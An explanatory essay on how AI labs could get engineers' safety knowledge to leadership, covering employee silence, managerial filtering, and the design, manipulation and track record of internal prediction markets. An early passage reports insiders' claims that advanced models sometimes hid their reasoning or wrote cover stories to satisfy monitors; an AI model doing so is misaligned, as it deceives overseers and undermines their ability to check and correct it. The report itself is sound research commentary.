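# Tapping Dispersed Employee Knowledge About Safety Problems Inside AI Labs

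## What engineers know about model risk and why leaders may not hear it

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Their engineers and researchers run the tests, read the logs and build the safeguards, so most of what a lab knows about a model's dangers starts with them. Leaders (the executives, safety committees and board members who can delay, change or stop a model's training or release) mostly see summaries of that work. Organisations in several industries have tried to get such dispersed knowledge to their leaders through internal prediction markets, scored forecasts, confidential incident reports, whistleblowing channels and formal procedures for dissent.

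On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which describes how far apart engineers and leadership may have drifted. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some insiders expected a technical fix, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees called executives out of touch with the severity of the risks, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

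In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". To improve security, Anthropic had already delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first large stage of training.

The article is good evidence that the worry exists at both companies, but an executive reading it could not tell whether 3% or 60% of the engineers shared it. People who talk to reporters select themselves, and Mills gives no count of the staff who disagree.

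Leaders also knew part of this already. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Anthropic had disclosed in August that its staff were heavily using a stronger model it had no plans to release, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). At least one warning reached leaders from their own researchers, whose security concerns led OpenAI to delay GPT-6.1 Astra in September, Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

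So "out of touch" could mean that executives never heard the concerns, that they heard them but judged the risk smaller, or that they agreed and carried on anyway. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) contrasted the labs' years of warnings with how enormously lucrative their business had become. Better information can solve the first problem, and it may reduce the disagreement in the second if executives can check the engineers' forecasting record. It does little about the third unless it also makes warnings harder to ignore.

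### Who decides

Few people have formal authority over a release. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework for catastrophic risks, internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or deployment. Afterwards, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing the board, receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the same risk.

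Under the April 2025 text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI was rewriting that framework by August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so details may have changed. Staff at both companies also have other routes. Anthropic takes anonymous or signed reports of noncompliance, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes "employee escalation" among the ways the company detects safety incidents. But what an engineer saw usually reaches decision-makers in a document or through a committee.

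### Facts, judgments and breaches

Engineers hold three kinds of knowledge about risk, and a route that suits one can be useless for another.

A fact is something a second person could check, such as that a team skipped a test or that a monitor stopped recording for a weekend. One true report is enough, because once an investigator has looked at the log, more reports of the same gap add nothing. Engineers therefore need a safe way to report facts to someone with the access and the duty to check them.

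A judgment is a belief about something nobody can check yet, such as that a safeguard will probably fail within a month of release. One engineer's judgment is weak evidence. It becomes useful when the lab combines it with other people's judgments, and later compares them all with what happened to learn whose deserve more weight.

Identifying a breach means comparing what happened with a rule, so a report of a breach needs to go to someone who understands the rule. The recipient also should not work under whoever broke the rule, since the rule-breaker may be the reporter's own manager.

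One episode can involve all three. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists the shortfalls it found in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation, the techniques that draw out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. The dates and the missing techniques were facts, and the late finish broke the letter of the policy. Whether any of this mattered was a judgment. Anthropic held that the delay had produced better evaluations and that the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. An engineer who had run those evaluations might have put the risk higher, but could not have recorded that view on a form for reporting missed deadlines.

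### Hayek's problem inside a company

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of why such knowledge is hard to collect. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued against central economic planning on the grounds that the knowledge an economy runs on exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. He conceded that a well-chosen body of experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with knowledge of time and place, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers sail half empty or an estate agent's knowledge of what is on offer this week. Statistics lose this knowledge because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences.

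A table of safety scores is a statistic in this sense. Suppose it shows that a model refused 97% of dangerous requests. The engineer who built the test may know something the score doesn't show, which is that most of the refusals came from one filter that another team plans to replace next week.

Hayek proposed leaving decisions to "the man on the spot" and using prices to give him the information he needs about everyone else. If a source of tin dries up, the price rises and users economise, although hardly any of them know what happened. A lab can delegate many daily choices, but the release of a model is a single decision that cannot be divided among its engineers. For that decision, the lab can borrow only Hayek's use of prices, and an internal prediction market is an attempt to create a price where none would arise by itself. Unlike tin users, who can economise without knowing why tin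 is scarce, leaders who learn that a safeguard has a 30% chance of failing must find out why before they can repair it. Hayek's argument also leaves a role for the expert committee, since much of what matters about a model is general scientific knowledge.

### Yes men

Employees, unlike traders in the tin market, sometimes have to tell a boss something unwelcome. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed how employees can come to echo their supervisors even when nobody is vain or vindictive. A firm wants a worker to put effort into finding something out, but it cannot observe the effort and often cannot check the finding. So the supervisor rewards answers that match the supervisor's own impression. A worker who has some idea of that impression then does best by reporting a guess at it instead of an honest estimate of the truth. Stronger rewards increase both effort and distortion.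 Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that the urge to conform probably pushes decisions towards the centre.

Applied to an AI lab, the model predicts trouble mainly when engineers report judgments. A skipped test leaves evidence, so a manager can check a report of it against more than their own opinion. When an engineer reports that a safeguard will probably fail, the manager has no such evidence unless it does fail.

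Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied to Prendergast that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honest reporting. But an ordinary performance review, in which a manager writes down an opinion of a subordinate, looks much more like Prendergast's set-up than like such a contract. Also, if leaders cancel a project on hearing bad news, the people who worked hardest on it lose the chance to see it succeed. An employer who wants early warnings therefore has to make employees at least as well off for speaking up as for keeping quiet. Interest in company prediction markets grew partly from the hope of freeing information "trapped in hierarchies for political reasons", as Cowgill and Zitzewitz put it in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013).

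### Silence from fear and silence from resignation

Researchers who study organisations have examined the same problem through surveys and interviews. They start by distinguishing employees who have no opinion to offer from employees who stay silent. *Reading the Wind*, a study of how leaders' negative emotions affect staff, defines silence as having a concern and consciously withholding it. Managers easily miss the distinction because the two look identical to them.

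People also stay silent for different reasons. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, separates "quiescent" silence, in which people keep quiet because of the danger to themselves, from "acquiescent" silence, in which they would like to speak but expect nothing to change. Acquiescent silence can follow from what the literature calls a "deaf effect", when an organisation neither hears nor acts on calls for change. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* cites earlier research in which employees said in interviews that they feared being labelled negative, damaging relationships and losing influence. It also lists the management habits that researchers most often link to silence, including failing to respond to suggestions and treating dissent as disloyalty when deciding promotions.

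Keeping a reporter's identity secret helps an engineer who is afraid to speak up, perhaps after watching OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in 2026 for disputed reasons. A colleague who has raised the same point twice without an answer needs some assurance that a named person must reply, which secrecy doesn't provide.

This evidence is self-reported and comes largely from hospitals and care services. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* points to a weakness in the usual questionnaires. When staff report how often fear of retaliation kept them quiet, researchers cannot tell whether the answer reflects a recent bad experience or a general belief about how the workplace operates. The studies are better evidence that silence takes several forms than of how common it would be in an AI lab.

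### Ten weak signs

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw, and each of ten engineers has noticed something slightly odd. Each oddity is 1.5 times as likely if the flaw exists as if it does not (a likelihood ratio of 1.5), so nobody would stop a release over any one of them.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the chance that the flaw exists divided by the chance that it does not. The starting odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. One sign multiplies them by 1.5, to 0.079, a probability of about 7%, so each engineer is right to be only faintly worried. If the ten signs are independent, together they multiply the starting odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. That raises the odds to about 3.0 and the probability to about 75%, which gives the company as a whole good reason to stop.

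That result depends heavily on the engineers' errors being independent. Engineers at one lab read the same dashboards and talk to each other, so a single faulty test can mislead several of them at once. If their readings are normally distributed and any two engineers' errors have correlation r, ten engineers' readings carry as much information as 10/(1 + 9r) independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent signs | Probability of a serious flaw |
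|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 7% |

A correlation of only 0.1 reduces the alarm by more than half. A leader who mistakes ten reports of one test result for ten separate discoveries will stop a model when the level of worry should have been 7%, and may trust the engineers less the next time. Someone therefore has to know where each worry came from, not just how many people are worried.

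Silence causes the opposite error, making leaders underestimate the risk. Suppose each engineer has a 60% chance of seeing an oddity if the flaw exists and a 40% chance if it does not, which gives the same ratio of 1.5. Each engineer who sees nothing then divides the odds of a flaw by 1.5. If all ten engineers independently see something, the probability of a flaw rises from 5% to 75%. But if only four speak up and a leader assumes that the other six saw nothing, the leader will calculate a probability of about 2%, lower than before anyone spoke.

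### Five layers of managers

An engineer who speaks up usually tells a manager, who must decide whether to pass the warning on. If a warning must go through five managers to reach the people who make the decision, and each passes it on with probability 0.8, the chance that it arrives is 0.8^5, or about 33%. About two thirds of warnings would be lost without any manager behaving badly. For 90% to arrive, each manager would have to pass on about 98% of the warnings they receive.

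The figure of 0.8 is an assumption, but managers do keep things to themselves. *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare*, a study of municipal care services during the Covid-19 pandemic, found that 41% of first-line managers were often silent, mainly from fear or resignation. Those responsible for more than 30 employees reported more silence of every type. The study suggests that people who relay warnings have the same reasons to hold back as those who raise them, though it doesn't provide a forwarding rate for an AI lab.

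Managers can also soften a message without blocking it. If the ten independent signs have produced odds of 3 to 1 and each of five managers lowers the odds by a factor of 1.5, together they cancel the effect of five signs. Leadership then hears a probability of about 29% instead of 75%.

Adding a second route that loses warnings at the same rate would raise a warning's chance of reaching leaders from 33% to about 55%, provided the two routes fail independently. The gain is smaller if both pass through the same reluctant vice-president. A direct line to a single recipient who forwards four warnings in five would raise the chance to 80%.

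## How an internal prediction market turns private knowledge into a probability

An internal prediction market gives leadership an estimate without relying on managers to pass it on. Employees buy and sell contracts on a future event, and the price of a contract serves as an estimate of the event's probability. For example, suppose a lab's safety team has promised that a new monitoring system will cover all internal use of an unreleased model by 31 March, and the weekly status report shows the project on track. One engineer elsewhere in the company knows that the monitor's underlying logging software keeps crashing, and another knows that a key colleague is about to resign. Both could bet that the team will miss the deadline, even though neither would write to the chief executive about it.

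### From the question to the payout

The organisers begin by writing a question that an outsider could settle afterwards. It should specify the date, the evidence and who will judge the outcome. For example, "Will the monitor run on at least 99% of sessions on 31 March, according to an access log read by a named person in another department?" is better than "Will monitoring be ready?", because people could disagree about what counts as ready. The organisers also need rules for awkward cases, such as the company cancelling the model in February.

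*Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a report by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland for the lending company Upstart, lists writing questions among the main difficulties of running a company market. A question has to be clear-cut and concern something that employees know about and managers are unsure about. Google's markets, as Cowgill and Zitzewitz describe, focused on quarterly goals that already came with a number or a deadline, which made questions easier to write. When a goal concerned a quantity, such as the number of Gmail users, an expert divided the possible results into five ranges that seemed equally likely, and Google offered a contract on each.

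The organisers then give every trader the same stake, usually in play money. Equal stakes matter because prices lean towards the beliefs of the best-funded traders, who need not be the best informed, as Rothschild and Sethi (2015) point out. Stakes become unequal later as some people win and others lose, which helps if the winners are better forecasters.

Each "yes" contract pays 1 credit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. For an engineer who thinks the chance is 30%, the contract is worth 0.30 credits on average, so she can expect to profit by selling at 0.54. Each sale pushes the price down, and she stops when it reaches 0.30, or earlier if she is cautious or short of credits. Once nobody sees enough profit to keep trading, leadership can read the price as a rough probability. One engineer who has seen the crash reports can affect the price more than twenty colleagues who read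 the status report and did not trade.

On 31 March the referee reads the log, the winning contracts pay out, and the company converts the credits into prizes or a ranking.

### Double auctions and market makers

Most prediction markets work like a stock exchange. They use a continuous double auction, in which traders post offers to buy and sell, and a trade takes place when two offers meet. The exchange takes no risk. Google used a double auction in which employees could also swap 1 credit for a full set of contracts, one for each possible outcome, and sell the ones they thought were overpriced.

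A double auction needs someone on the other side of every trade. If an engineer learns something but no colleague has left an offer open, the price doesn't change. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, call this the thin-market problem, and it would be severe in a market open only to the few dozen people cleared to know about a secret model. In the laboratory experiments in *Prediction Markets*, when there were few traders and the information was complex, the double auction did worse than an iterated poll, in which people give estimates over several rounds.

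The economist Robin Hanson designed an alternative that works with any number of traders. It builds on the scoring rule, a formula that pays a single forecaster according to the stated probability and what then happened, so that an honest answer earns the most on average. Hanson, in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed market scoring rules, which act as a simple scoring rule when trading is thin and as an automated market maker when it is thick. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, set out how the payments work. Anyone may replace the current probability with a new one. That person receives the score for the new probability and pays the score for the old one. Under the logarithmic version, the profit is

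b × ln(new probability / old probability),

where both probabilities are those of the outcome that actually happens, and b is a number the organisers choose.

Traders never need to see this formula, because software can present the same rule as an ordinary market. Suppose there are n possible outcomes and traders hold q₁, q₂, … qₙ shares in them. The market maker keeps a running total, the cost function:

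C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

A buyer pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The current price of outcome i is

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)),

so the prices always add up to 1. If all outcomes start at the same price, the market maker can never lose more than b ln n. By 2010 this rule had become the standard automated market maker for prediction markets, with Yahoo and Microsoft among its users, according to Chen and Pennock.

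### A worked trade

If b is 100 and a yes-or-no question starts at a price of 0.5, the cost function equals 100 ln 2, or 69.3, before anyone trades. A trader who believes the chance of "yes" is 0.8 buys shares until the price reaches 0.8, which takes 100 ln 4, or about 139 shares. These purchases raise the cost function to 100 ln 5, or 160.9, and the trader pays the difference, about 92 credits.

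If the event happens, the 139 shares pay 139 credits and the trader gains 47. If it doesn't, the trader loses the 92 credits spent on them. By the trader's estimate, the expected gain is 0.8 × 47 − 0.2 × 92, or about 19 credits. It would have been about 17 if the trader had stopped at a price of 0.7, and about 15 at 0.9. A trader who cares only about expected gain therefore does best by moving the price to 0.8.

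A second engineer, who has seen the crash reports, puts the chance at 0.6. She buys about 98 "no" shares for 29 credits, which lowers the price to 0.6. If the event happens, the first trader gains 47 credits, she loses 29, and the market maker loses 18. If it doesn't happen, she gains 69, the first trader loses 92, and the market maker gains 22. Further trades would not change the market maker's totals if the price ended at 0.6, because its gain or loss for each outcome depends only on the opening and final prices.

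The choice of b sets both the budget and how hard it is to move the price:

| b | Shares needed to move the price from 0.5 to 0.8 | Cost to the trader | Expected gain if the chance is 0.8 | Company's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| 100 | 139 | 92 | 19 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 1,386 | 916 | 193 | 693 |

Chen and Pennock describe choosing b as "more art than science". If b is small, one careless purchase can swing the price, but if it is large, an engineer with only 100 credits can barely move the price, however good her evidence.

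Cowgill and Zitzewitz note that an obviously wrong opening price lets whoever logs in first make an easy profit, which is discouraging if people trade for bragging rights. But the market maker's loss is limited to b ln n only when all outcomes start at the same price. If the organisers open a yes-or-no question at 5% with b = 100 and the event happens, the market maker could lose 100 ln 20, or about 300 credits. Such losses would be rare if 5% was a fair estimate, and the expected loss would be at most about 20 credits. Hanson showed that a sponsor minimises its expected loss by opening at its own honest estimate.

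The rule guarantees honesty only for people who trade once. Someone who can trade again may bluff, for example by pushing the price the wrong way and later profiting from colleagues who followed. Chen and Pennock report that the risk depends on how the traders' information is related. If their clues are independent once the outcome is known, like separate noisy readings of one fault, everyone's best strategy is to reveal what they know at the first opportunity. With other patterns of information, revealing it immediately may not be the best strategy.

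### Why anyone would trade

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves that, under certain conditions, two employees will never trade, even if they have different information. This no-trade theorem applies when both are risk-averse, interpret evidence in the same way, and have no reason to trade except to win a bet. Each must also know that the other accepts the deal willingly, know that the other knows this, and so on.

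The intuition is that someone's willingness to bet against you is evidence against your side of the bet. Milgrom and Stokey give the example of an even-money bet between two people who each hold a private clue. Going by their own clue, each expects to win two times in three, so naive bettors would both accept. But each can work out which clues would make the other refuse, and which further refusals would follow. After this reasoning, both could accept only if the chances were exactly even, and anyone slightly averse to risk would turn that bet down. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's joke about not joining any club that would have him.

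A double auction without a subsidy has this problem because every credit one trader wins comes from another. An automated market maker avoids it in two ways. It has no private information, so traders have no reason to be suspicious when it accepts their bet, and the company has agreed in advance to lose money to people who improve the forecast.

On public exchanges, customers who bet badly subsidise the market. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million trades on the exchange Kalshi and found that traders bet too heavily on "yes" in markets that mostly ended in "no". Their losses helped cover what market makers lost to better-informed traders. A market among forty safety engineers can't rely on a steady supply of such traders.

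How much a market pays its traders also limits what its sponsor learns. In *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that many supposed failures of prediction markets are failures to get information for free. Markets once gave a high probability that weapons of mass destruction would be found in Iraq. Hanson quotes the economists Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, who said that those markets had no information to aggregate. He replied that some people had direct knowledge, but the markets offered them too little to share it. An engineer who fears for her job may likewise decide that an expected gain of 19 credits is too little for sharing what she knows.

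Credits are valuable only for the prizes or recognition they bring. Google spent $10,000 a quarter on prizes, or about $25 to $100 per active trader, and Ford gave away several $100 gift certificates. Koch Industries, a maker of basic materials, paid nothing but publicised its best traders. Google and Ford awarded their prizes by lottery, with chances proportional to each trader's credits. A poor forecaster can win a lottery, but a single prize for the top trader would be worse. Someone in twentieth place would have little to lose by staking all their credits on an event with a 5% chance, and enough such bets would inflate the price of unlikely events, including the rare disasters that a lab most wants to forecast.

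### Pushing the price

A manager whose bonus depends on the monitoring project might buy "yes" contracts just to reassure executives. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.3, the price is also 0.3, and the manager pushes it up to 0.6. With b at 100, the manager expects to lose about 18 credits, which matters little because the credits are play money. Anyone who knows the true chance can expect to gain the same 18 credits by pushing the price back to 0.3.

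Hanson and the economist Ryan Oprea built a theory on that second trader's profit. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) models a manipulator who wants the price to reach a target that the other traders don't know. The average target has no effect on the price, because the other traders allow for it. More uncertainty about the target can even make prices more accurate on average, since it raises the returns to informed trading. Hanson concedes in *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Overcoming Bias, that a particular purchase can still move a particular price. His claim concerns the average over everything a manipulator might want, and it is conditional on open entry ("If most anyone can play").

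A secret project does not meet that condition. The people best able to correct the manager may lack clearance to trade, and those with clearance may have run out of credits or may report to the manager. Cowgill and Zitzewitz raise the same concern about company markets in general. A commenter under Hanson's post asked how an insider with unique evidence could prove that they were not a manipulator. If other traders trade against every unexplained price move, they may also cancel out the trades of the one engineer who has seen the crash reports.

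Even in open markets, traders are slow to correct a manipulated price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran an experiment on 817 markets at Manifold, a public site with its own play currency and an automated market maker. They randomly raised the price by 5 percentage points in some markets, lowered it by 5 in others, and left the rest alone. The 10-point gap between the raised and lowered groups was still about 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 points after 60 days. Within a week, traders had undone 33% of the change in markets with more traders than the median, but only 17% in smaller ones. In a simulation with 11 traders, the price settled after recovering only about 40% of the way.

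In the simulation, the push lasted longer when traders treated the price itself as evidence. On Manifold, traders undid 47% of the push within a week on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, but only 23% on other questions. This fits the simulation, though the difference could be chance, and the two groups of questions may have differed in other ways. Still, a lab could cheaply publish a second, independent forecast beside the market price.

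Equal stakes also limit how far one person can move the price. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), which simulates a rich, biased trader among people who partly follow the price, notes that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from markets with strict limits on individual positions. Suspicion of manipulation can do harm even when nobody attempts it. In the experiments reported in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, it led managers to rely too little on the price and choose worse policies.

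### Changing the outcome

Employees can also win a bet by changing what happens. In Chen and Pennock's example, a developer who has bet on a late delivery date can work slowly. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models this for a project with a deadline, where each trader can raise or lower the odds of success at a cost. Optimists bet on success and then help the project, while pessimists bet against it and then obstruct it.

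Some of this effort cancels out and is wasted, but usually not all of it. In the version with two equally cautious traders, the one whose belief is closer to 50% works harder, because the same push on the odds changes a middling probability more than an extreme one. A push that lifts a 50% chance to 62% would lift a 10% chance only to about 15%. When the price is below 0.5, the optimist's belief is closer to 50%, so the net effect helps the project. Leadership still gets information from the price, but the market has changed the project's chance of success, which it was supposed to measure.

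Hanson and Oprea rely on outsiders entering the market to correct the price. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that every trader is an insider who can affect the project, and that everyone knows it. A lab would fall between the two, since a few traders could delay the monitor but most could not. Banning project insiders from trading would remove the temptation to sabotage the project, but it would also exclude the people who know most. If insiders could bet only on success, they would have no reward for sabotage, but they also couldn't use the market to warn anyone. Chen and Pennock describe payment rules designed so that nobody gains from harming the company, but the worst-case cost of those rules grows with the number of traders.

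A cheaper defence against manipulation is to have the market pay out on an outcome that is harder for traders to move. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied contracts on the exchange Polymarket that paid out if Bitcoin's price rose over five minutes. Some traders appear to have bet on one side and then traded Bitcoin itself in the last ten seconds to make that side win. In the suspicious cases, outcomes priced as at least 90% likely failed 34% of the time when the late trading ran against them, compared with 1% normally. The 921 accounts that Dai and colleagues identified as manipulators had made $7.4 million in 79 days. After Polymarket began settling the contracts on an average price over the final minute, the same accounts made $8,000 in the same length of time. Choosing accounts by their past profits exaggerates the fall, but the burst of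 last-second Bitcoin trading also largely disappeared.

The monitoring question has the same weakness, because the team could switch the monitor on for 31 March and off the next day. Averaging the log over all of April would make this much harder.

### What anonymity protects

Supporters of company markets argue that open, anonymous trading improves the flow of information, according to Giberson's *Prediction Markets and the Flow of Information Inside Organizations*. Hiding names on the trading screen protects an engineer from a colleague's casual curiosity, but the operator still has to know whose account to credit. A market with prizes is therefore confidential, not anonymous. Google's records let Cowgill and Zitzewitz link trades to job and project assignments, and even to friendships that employees had listed in a survey.

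In a small group, colleagues may be able to guess who traded without seeing the records. If only three people knew about the crashing software and the price falls an hour after their meeting, the manager will suspect those three. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) describes a statistical method that can identify the informed traders from trading data alone.

Rankings reveal more about who made which trades. Hanson noted in a discussion on Overcoming Bias that a company can publish traders' overall scores while keeping individual trades anonymous. That works if each score combines dozens of questions. But if only one market pays out in a week and one engineer's balance jumps by 98 credits, everyone can see who bet against the project. The company could publish scores once a quarter and show only a daily price, although updating the price less often would also make it harder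 for other traders to notice when someone pushes it and correct it.

Anonymity also protects a manager who props up the price, since traders who can't see who is buying can't discount the purchase. It also makes saboteurs harder to catch. In *Market Sabotage is Rare*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that the danger of sabotage is greatest for events that are easy to influence, and advised anyone worried about it to make sure a court could subpoena the trading records. A lab that follows this advice has to keep a list of traders' names, which a vindictive executive would want to see. An outside operator could hold the names and give the company only the price, under written rules about who may ask for a name and on what grounds.

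## How accurate company prediction markets have been, and where they were too optimistic

Koleman Strumpf wrote in the introduction to The Journal of Prediction Markets' *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (2009) that more than a hundred companies had run internal prediction markets by then. Economists have published forecasting records for only a few of them. Most of the markets with published records did at least as well as the company's existing forecasts. But the largest was far too optimistic about whether teams would finish projects on time, and a lab would want to ask a similar question about its safeguards.

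### Early trials

The research begins with Gerhard Ortner's 1998 description of a market at Siemens, where employees bet on whether a software project would meet its deadline. One project can't show how accurate a market is. If the price was 80% and the team met the deadline, 80% may have been a good estimate or a lucky one. It takes dozens of questions to test calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

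*Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes 12 markets at Hewlett-Packard between October 1996 and May 1999, 11 on product sales and one on the staff profit-sharing bonus. Chen and Plott divided the possible results into eight to ten ranges, and each share in the correct range paid $1. Between 7 and 26 people traded in each market, at lunchtime and in the evenings for a week. Most worked in marketing or finance. Chen and Plott added about five people from the company's research laboratories who knew little about the products, because earlier experiments had suggested that a few uninformed traders make it easier for everyone else to trade.

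The company had its own official forecast for eight of the 12 results:

| Product | Actual sales | Official forecast | Market forecast | Official error | Market error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 220 | 249 | 230 | 13.2% | 4.6% |
| B | 1,152 | 1,838 | 1,794 | 59.5% | 55.7% |
| C | 1,840 | 1,681 | 1,690 | 8.6% | 8.1% |
| D | 2,210 | 1,501 | 1,512 | 32.1% | 31.6% |
| B, later month | 128 | 90 | 97 | 29.7% | 24.5% |
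| C, later month | 2,002 | 2,084 | 1,861 | 4.1% | 7.0% |
| D, later month | 1,788 | 1,786 | 1,746 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| E | 166 | 119 | 125 | 28.3% | 24.9% |

The market's forecast was more accurate than the official one in six of eight cases. If each forecast were equally likely to be closer, the market would win at least six about 14% of the time. The market's average error was 19.8%, against 22.0% for the official forecast. In three of the market's six wins, the two forecasts were within 3% of each other, and when the official forecast for product B was wildly wrong, so was the market's. The forecasts may have been similar because, according to anecdotes Chen and Plott heard, staff sometimes used the market when preparing the official forecast.

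The market did better at predicting whether the official forecast would be too high or too low. Chen and Plott checked whether it put more probability above or below the official figure, and the actual result fell on the favoured side all eight times. Coin tosses would do that once in 256 tries, but one of the eight is weak evidence because sales of 1,788 were almost exactly what the company had forecast.

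Some of the smallest markets did badly. Two with 12 traders missed by about 50%, though another with only seven missed by 10%. The company had no official forecast for these products, so they may simply have been hard to predict.

Intel tried a system based on pari-mutuel betting, the method used at racetracks, where all stakes go into a pool that the winning bettors share. Gillen, Plott and Shum (2017), in *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation*, found that the system's sales forecasts were very accurate, especially over short periods and for direct sales channels, and "often" better than Intel's own. Their 2014 working paper, *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation*, reported that the system's forecasts were better 59% of the time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz counted 46 combinations of product and period in the Intel trial. If the 59% comes from a sample of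 about that size, it is only slightly more than one standard error above 50%.

Microsoft's Henry Berg and Todd Proebsting ran a variety of markets, but their article in The Journal of Prediction Markets covers the formulas and practical settings of an automated market maker, so it is more useful for building a market than for judging how accurate its forecasts are.

### Google, Ford and Koch Industries

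The largest study compares three markets that companies had started for their own purposes. In 2013 Cowgill and Zitzewitz circulated a draft that named all three companies. The version that Cowgill and Zitzewitz published in 2015 calls Koch Industries "Firm X". The detailed figures for all three come from the draft:

| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
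| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Trades per question | 262 | 62 | 9 |
| Main subjects | Company goals, outside news, fun | Weekly car sales, popularity of new features | Economic figures, commodity prices, politics |

Google let every employee trade. A third of its questions were for fun, such as how good the next Star Wars film would be. Ford invited employees from marketing, engineering and vehicle design to trade. Koch hand-picked 58 employees, and 57 of them took part, averaging 220 trades each.

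Few of the 1,764 questions are closely relevant to an AI lab. Almost all of Koch's questions were about events outside the company, and about two thirds of Ford's were about sales. Only about 40 questions, all at Google, were about whether a project would be finished on time, and another 27 or so were about the quality of a Google product.

### Markets against experts

Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the markets with experts by mean squared error, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A ratio below 1 means that the market did better:

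| Market | Expert forecast | Size of comparison | Market error ÷ expert error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly sales | Professional forecaster | 6 models over 13 weeks | 0.742 | 0.104 |
| Google, demand | Ranges chosen with a product manager | 52 questions | 0.727 | 0.00004 |
| Koch, economic figures in ranges | Ranges chosen with an expert | 185 questions | 0.924 | 0.002 |
| Koch, economic figures above or below a threshold | Threshold chosen as an even bet | 296 questions | 0.908 | 0.002 |

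Squaring the errors makes the differences look bigger. Taking square roots gives a typical market error about 14% smaller than the expert's at Ford, 15% smaller at Google and 4 or 5% smaller at Koch.

Ford provides the fairest comparison, because the company uses its forecaster's figures to plan production and order parts, and very few traders could see those figures, so most could not simply copy them. But the sample is small, and if the market and the forecaster were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) quotes a passage from the published paper that gives the same 25% improvement and p-value.

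Google's comparison has a much smaller p-value, but its expert forecasts are much weaker. The product manager for Gmail, for example, helped set the ranges for the contracts on the number of users but was not asked for a forecast. Cowgill and Zitzewitz later treated the midpoint of the middle range as one. Some managers consulted past data, but Cowgill and Zitzewitz acknowledge that they may have put in less effort than Ford's forecaster. The traders also had an unfair advantage because they could see the ranges before trading and had only to improve on the manager's opinion. Koch's traders had the same advantage.

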